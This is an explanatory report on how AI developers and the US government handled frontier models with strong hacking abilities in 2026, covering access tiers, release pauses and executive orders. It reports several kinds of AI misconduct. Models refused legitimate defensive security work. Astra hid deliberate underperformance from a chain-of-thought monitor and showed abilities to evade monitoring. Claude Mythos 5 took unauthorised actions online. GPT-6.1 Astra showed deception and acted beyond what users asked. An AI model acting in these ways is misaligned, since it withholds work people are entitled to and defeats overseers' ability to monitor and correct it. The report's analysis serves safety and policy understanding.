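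On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, its first for any model. It also declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had promised a halt if it had a confirmed Critical model without adequate safeguards, but by its own account this never happened. It slowed its work on Astra during August but did not stop it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it rated Astra under the old definitions.

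OpenAI's experts tested Astra by asking it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a copy of the browser that lacked some of the real product's protections. It needed 12 more hours to make the attack work on the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

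Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while the main published examples from OpenAI's own experts are one browser and one operating system. A stricter reading could have left Astra at High, so the rating was probably cautious, and the speed of the release is easier to criticise than the rating.

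OpenAI had planned its safeguards around a few disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. It trained Astra to refuse more often. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for Sol. Forlini points out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5% (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch much of what gets through.

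OpenAI also kept the strongest cyber functions from the public. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to prove that software flaws were exploitable by writing working attacks. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI planned for approved defenders. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, had full use of these functions.

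Some objected that OpenAI had restricted too much. The company acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work and that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking, Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Anthropic's models had already blocked defensive work in July, when they refused to help Hugging Face deal with the break-in, Forlini writes. The staggered rollout also frustrated customers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

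Other critics thought OpenAI had released Astra too soon. TechRadar reports that many experts considered the testing of its reasoning and monitoring inadequate. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Astra's is harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing the model on longer, independent tasks.

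Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and in another test, a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This is a problem for the whole framework, which depends on tests to show when a model has crossed a threshold. It hardly matters for cyber, where Astra already has the top rating, but it makes the lower ratings in other areas less reliable.

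### Doubts about a model's own conduct

The Astra safeguards had to address both the fear that someone would misuse the model and the fear that the model would do something harmful that nobody asked for, as happened at Hugging Face. Vetting customers helps with misuse but does little about a model's own conduct, because a trustworthy user can set a task that the model pursues by breaking into someone else's system. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove that danger either, which is why the developers paused training and testing in the summer of 2026 as well as delaying releases.

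Anthropic's pause followed three incidents that it disclosed in July. In one, a contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, took unauthorised actions online during a test that intentionally gave it internet access. The model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after encountering evidence that they were real, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took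 unauthorized actions*.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model less than four weeks earlier, which suggests that good behaviour in one version does not reliably carry over to the next.

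| When in 2026 | What the developer held back | For how long | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model with safeguards | Misuse |
| July to August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Conduct |
| July to August | Anthropic: riskier training and some cyber tests | Several weeks for most of the training | Conduct |
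| August | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6 Astra and some work on it | Some weeks | Both |
| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Conduct |
| November | Anthropic: public release and full internal use of a new model | At least six weeks | Both |

Fear of a national-security attack by hackers only partly explains why developers held back models in 2026. After July, most delays had at least as much to do with whether developers could control their own models.

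### Whether competition weakens the promises

A developer that holds back a model risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their rules with rivals in mind. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said that it might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. To use the new clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, because neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's, but a third developer with no such rule could still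 lead both to weaken theirs.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its promises would lead to legislation or a treaty, but they had not. He also argued that a company that stopped while others went ahead would lose its credibility on the risks. Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of the policy, said the old promise had created pressure for internal risk assessments to understate what models could do, presumably because a frank assessment might have forced a halt. Anthropic still promises to keep to its original terms if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

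Kaplan's argument is about marginal risk. If OpenAI releases something dangerous, Anthropic adds little danger by releasing the equivalent. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted that logic but found the change disquieting because it amounted to admitting that voluntary commitments do not work. He also thought it would be more accurate for Anthropic to say it "will not" make such commitments alone than that it "cannot". Another weakness of the argument is that every leading developer can make it about the others, which leaves none of them with a reason to stop first.

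Developers held back more after February 2026 than before, even though their written commitments had become weaker, which suggests that competition had not stripped these commitments of all force. OpenAI cancelled a launch, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it. The companies probably became more cautious because the dangers had become more concrete and because other pressures countered competition. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

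Competition still affects the size of the pauses, which lasted weeks, covered part of each company's work, and mostly came after something had gone wrong. It also affects how companies talk about them. In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and OpenAI looked more cautious. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Nolan describes the companies as competing to appear the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave.

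"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed that summer by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help create a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The letter is consistent with Kaplan's reasoning, because a company that will not stop alone can still ask for a rule that stops everyone. Signing also requires little sacrifice until such a rule exists. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

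In the most recent case, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay its latest model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had found its misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models need. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring, so both fears again influenced its decisions. Amodei called such delays costly and said that Anthropic might extend this one if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. He also favoured legislation that would let a federal body decide when a training pause is warranted, and suggested that Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it.

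## How access is limited and who is let in

A developer can also run a trusted access scheme, which lets vetted users do things with a model that the general public can't do with the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes for cybersecurity. They combine several controls because each one misses something.

### The parts of an access limit

Vetting means checking who a user is and, in stricter schemes, what work they do and how well they protect their account. OpenAI lets people prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which an outside company processes (Willison, 2026). This check ties an account to a person whom OpenAI can ban, but it does little to predict what that person will do, and it fails if somebody else takes over the account.

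The developer then gives the user a tier of capability, which may be a different model or the same model with looser safeguards. Tiers are hard to separate in cybersecurity because a defender proving that a flaw is real has to write much the same program as an attacker.

Classifiers check individual requests and answers. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 check an answer as the model generates it. If they flag a possible serious violation, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. But users can lie about their purpose. The state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code in 2025 had passed off its work to the model as defensive testing, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

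After blocking a request, the system can refuse outright or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This gives honest users an answer, though probably a worse one. Attackers can also get any help that the weaker model can give and doesn't refuse, so routing only restricts access to abilities that the stronger model alone has.

Reviewing an account for patterns across many conversations helps to distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional who uses the same vocabulary. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). But a review often starts after the model has answered, and an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts leaves less of a pattern in each.

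Reviewers need records, so developers have started to require them. Anthropic stores all traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, which warns that governments might also see data kept for safety monitoring. Some businesses have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider stores nothing. *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for Anthropic's verification programme, stated that these businesses were not currently eligible. A hospital with strict confidentiality rules may therefore have to choose between its privacy terms and the better tool. Thirty days is also short for an investigation, since a victim may take months to notice a break-in.

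### One model at two levels of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in June. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

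Anthropic's main precaution against this was a wide safety margin, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as some requests to find security flaws. The safety margin consists of further requests that Anthropic blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

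A wide margin catches more of the dangerous requests that a classifier would otherwise miss. It also limits what jailbreaks can do. One that slightly fools the classifier unlocks only the probably harmless requests in the margin, and an attacker needs a stronger one to get at the dangerous requests. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including one that Amazon researchers had found. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

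At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most people never ask a model about security, so the rate for security researchers was probably much higher.

### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more honest people than attackers. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security-related requests in a day, of which 100 are dangerous. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of widening the margin.

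| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 99,900 | 1,998 (2%) | 5,994 (6%) |
| Share of blocked requests that are dangerous | 4.5% | 1.6% |

In general, if a share *p* of requests is dangerous, and the classifier blocks a fraction *d* of the dangerous requests and a fraction *h* of the harmless ones, then the dangerous share of blocked requests is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*h*). With the narrow margin, about 2% of all requests would have to be dangerous for half of the blocked requests to be dangerous, compared with only 0.1% in the example.

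The wide margin stops an additional four dangerous requests and blocks an additional 3,996 harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That could be a good trade if one of the four would have led to a blackout, but it is a poor one if the attackers can get the same help from another model, which is the question of marginal risk.

The example treats each request separately, but an attacker can try again. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the narrow margin, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Account review helps because 20 blocked requests from one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than one blocked request.

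Vetting also prevents needless blocks. Suppose trustworthy users send half of the harmless requests. A developer that identifies these users and applies the narrow margin to them would avoid about 2,000 such blocks a day, while nearly all the dangerous requests would still face the full safeguards.

### What defenders said about being blocked

Complaints began well before Fable 5. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in April 2026 security researchers found Claude Code had started to block work it had done a few days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, met the same error each time he tried to resume a session. According to AppSec Santa (2026), Claude Code refused to discuss a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Claude Code with another defender who was analysing it.

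Both errors pointed users to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards for approved security work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security professional, describes getting approval a few days after applying. That is a long wait for someone dealing with an intruder, though only a small nuisance for a researcher.

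These are individual stories, and people who had no trouble were less likely to write about their experience. But the problem affected more than one company's models. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic hand-picked the first members of Project Glasswing, its access programme for Mythos Preview. The programme started in April with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Besides free use of the model, Anthropic offered $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model's list price was $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million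 output tokens.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, although the White House had opposed a smaller expansion in April. The new members filled gaps in the project's coverage of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two entry criteria: the organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements, and a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic, which for most partners meant that it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members (CP24, 2026), so outsiders cannot easily check how it applied these criteria.

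The first criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people while giving access to as few users as possible. When a company that makes widely used software fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the patch benefits. But a local utility may also have old or custom-built systems that no large vendor will examine. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 partners.

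### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI, by contrast, launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. Willison pointed out that people who wanted the strongest tools still had to fill in a separate application form.

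By May the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI illustrated in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a publicly known flaw. The same model with trusted access wrote one for a test environment but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialised work such as authorised attack exercises, would do both.

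In August OpenAI reorganised the access levels under Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports how often each model complied with requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3%, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%.

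The test measures whether a model complies with requests more than how skilled it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were shorter. Much of the benefit an organisation gets from Red is that the model doesn't refuse the work.

The rules have become tighter for newer models, as OpenAI's current terms show.

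| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals |
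| GPT-6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An individual must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Since September, OpenAI has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account harder to steal. An organisation may have to describe its security capabilities and the work it plans to do. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, although the company wanted objective criteria. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

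Members may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. Security vendors that want to build the models into their products need a separate partnership, and 16 major vendors had one by August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

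The two companies' schemes have since moved closer together. In August OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals and organisations, but it now reserves Red for businesses, with a few exceptions. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber for a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three tiers, which include a Mythos model. Customers on its enterprise plan or API can apply for any tier, while those on smaller plans can apply for one, Defense Access.

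### When the limits failed

The strictest of these schemes was quickly breached. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few members of a private online forum got into the model without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Anthropic can cut off intruders who use a hosted model, but the breach shows that a short list of approved organisations does not guarantee that everyone else is kept out.

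Containment can also fail inside a developer's own test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame July's break-in at Hugging Face on human decisions, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and had not isolated them properly. They argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how organisations deploy and contain models.

Trusted access makes containment more important because it gives models with reduced safeguards to hundreds or thousands of customers, who then have to contain them. OpenAI acknowledged in August that such models carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment. It advised Daybreak customers to keep the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. Much of this is advice that a busy security team could ignore.

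### What developers of open-weight models can do

Developers of open-weight models cannot vet users or review accounts once people have downloaded the weights, so their best opportunities to limit misuse come before publication. One is to announce a model some time before publishing its weights so that others can test it, though this is useful only if the developer is prepared to change its plans. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment in which they found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

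Toh and Jain suggest licences that restrict use, downloads that require registration, and tests of whether safeguards survive attempts to train them away. Registration is a weak control because one registered user can pass the file to everyone else. Toh and Jain do not think these measures are enough for the most capable models, and would let only vetted organisations use those models, without publishing the weights. They also want public regulators, not developers, to administer the tiers of access.

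Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for people to misuse even after someone removes its safeguards. People who download a filtered model can still train it on the missing material if they have the data and computing power.

Filtering is also unlikely to remove most of a model's hacking skill. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's cyber strength as a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software, which a developer can hardly filter out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

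### Who was left waiting

The US government's civilian cyber-defence agency was not among the first users of Mythos Preview. Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) before the April announcement. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, in Defense One, reports that the agency did not get full access until June. Even then, the White House had not given it clear instructions on how to use the model. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and defends government networks, had access by April.

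Smaller operators had less money and expertise than the first Glasswing partners, and OpenAI has done more to reach them. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support, and aimed to use it up within six months. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, electric grids, local governments, community banks and other organisations with limited security resources. The following week, OpenAI promised half-price Blue access to every government body whose identity it could verify. Part of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so the commitment probably costs the company less than that. A water utility with no security staff may also struggle to use even a free model.

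Independent open-source maintainers write and repair software that large companies depend on. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), O'Shei argues that identity checks favour companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while maintainers have to deal with flaws found with other people's models. He welcomes the head start for defenders but thinks the wider software ecosystem still has to prepare for similar models to become widely available. Anthropic funds open-source security groups, and OpenAI supports Patch the Planet, a project that helps maintainers handle flaws found with AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

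Allied governments' access depends on both American AI companies and the US government. By June OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, and Glasswing had foreign members. But when Anthropic began restoring access to Mythos 5 after the US order barring foreign nationals from using it, a set of American organisations regained access first. International partners had to wait for further talks with the US government.

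### Access by nationality and the push for national AI

The first argument for reserving a powerful model for a country's own nationals is that hackers working for rival states are among the people best able to use it for a serious attack, and American courts can do little to punish them. The White House has also accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. Keeping foreign users out would make this harder. And if there is not enough computing power for everyone, a government will want its own defenders to get access first.

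Nationality, however, is a poor guide to how someone will use a model. A rule based on it excludes a Canadian who protects an American bank but admits an American criminal. Such a rule is also hard to enforce. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so in June it cut off all users, including the American defenders whom the order was presumably meant to favour. State-backed hackers can also borrow or steal an identity. Allies run much of the same software as the United States, so a flaw that a German or Japanese team finds and reports can be fixed for Americans too. Nationality could reasonably be one factor in vetting users of a model with few safeguards, but a developer can learn more from a user's organisation, purpose and account security.

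The June order made clear how much allied governments depend on foreign AI. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, without any contractual remedy. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the countries producing it can now withdraw it within days. The obvious response is "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself.

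Woodward and Rogoyski think only part of this is realistic. The cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Few other countries could keep up, but most could run existing models on machines within their borders, under their own laws and with their own data. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access, pooling resources with neighbouring countries, training specialists and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

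Open-weight models are a real fallback, although they still lag behind the best closed ones. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so an ally that wants to depend less on Washington may end up relying on Chinese technology. A downloaded copy would keep working after a political dispute, but the ally would still depend on a Chinese developer for the next version.

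Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger to allies lies in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A government can fix many of those without a frontier model.

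## How the US government entered release decisions

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their own which customers could use their strongest hacking models. By late June, US officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one, and the company was waiting for the government's agreement before releasing a finished model to the public. Congress had passed no law that clearly gave officials this role. They gained it mostly by asking, but by then they had also used export controls against two Anthropic models, so companies knew that officials might do more than ask.

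### Testing without a veto

Washington's earlier dealings with frontier developers were mainly about information. In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their models, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Skadden. That October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) summarised it. President Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

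Some voluntary testing continued. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or make the testing transparent to the public. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Government testers could warn a company about their findings, but the company still decided whether to release the model.

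### The objection to a wider Mythos release

In April 2026, the White House tried for the first time to influence who could use a particular model. About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more. Officials told the company they opposed this, for two reasons reported in Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*.

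One concern was misuse. Unauthorised users had already gained access to the model, and in late March Anthropic had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. Neither lapse was known to have led to an attack on infrastructure, but officials had some reason to doubt that Anthropic could control a larger group of users.

The other reason was computing capacity. Officials were unsure that Anthropic had enough to serve more organisations, and they worried that the model would become slower or less reliable for government staff already using it for security work. The government therefore wanted to limit access partly as a customer protecting its own service.

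The objection may have delayed the expansion but did not prevent it. The June expansion was about twice the size of the one proposed in April.

Meanwhile, officials were developing a more systematic approach, and in late April they briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was also drafting rules that would have the Pentagon test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. The order that Trump signed included only the first proposal.

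### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how restrictive the government's reviews should be and whether to make them mandatory. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing another version out of concern for America's lead in AI (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The signed order asks for access to advanced models no more than 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*).

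Under the order, several departments had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

A published test would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. But because the test is secret, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model qualifies. It has to ask officials, who share their assessments only "as appropriate".

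The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model under the order. Developers, by contrast, had been adding safeguards against biological misuse since 2025.

A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Press reports often described this as 30 days before public release, which Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues is a misreading. The order sets no date for release to anyone else. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the order contains no criteria for the choice. Just Security's analysis raises the possibility that a model might never reach the public if the developer and the government both preferred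 to keep it among those partners.

The order also set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads with help from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute the patches. When many teams point capable models at the same software, they find the same flaws, and its maintainers have to sort through all the reports. The clearinghouse responds to this problem, which Mythos had made worse. It could reduce the danger without restricting anyone's access to a model. However, the order provided no new money for it, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the 2027 fiscal year.

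Under a passage in Section 3(c) that both sides of the later argument quote, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Developers can therefore decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service listed this among the order's possible gaps, along with a threshold that might cover too few models and a review that might be too short to find the dangers. It also noted that the review could create a security risk, because the government would collect sensitive details about models and software flaws, and hackers would want to break into the systems holding them.

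### The government as a customer

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which aims to speed up the use of AI for national security. It directs the security agencies to arrange with developers for agency staff to have wide access to the strongest frontier models. The models the agencies adopt must be reliable, controllable and operate within the law. The memorandum also directs officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI technology, which could be important if it prevents the theft of model weights.

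NSPM-11 and the executive order are in tension. In one, officials treat frontier models as dangerous enough to examine before other people get them, and in the other, they want their own staff to have the models as soon as possible. These aims are compatible if the government is simply trying to stay ahead of attackers. But the NSA has little reason to set a high threshold for which models count as dangerous, because it helps make that decision and also benefits from early access to those models.

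### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government's most direct involvement in a release came before the order's review process existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when it prepared to launch the model in late June. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launching it.

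An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's test results partly supported the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete one on its own. OpenAI placed Sol below the "Critical" level in its safety framework and thought it was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

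The limited preview started on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to allow so few, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

OpenAI also objected in its launch announcement, saying that it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had accepted the limits as the quickest route to a broad release, and hoped that the new executive order would lead to a "repeatable process" for later models. It was therefore objecting to a review in which officials chose the customers without a settled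 procedure, rather than to government review as such.

The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released it the next day. The restriction had lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for in a memo to staff. That was shorter than the delays developers imposed on themselves later in the year, and it probably did little lasting harm to OpenAI. It also gave defenders little time to find and patch flaws before everyone else got the model, so the main benefit was presumably the extra testing.

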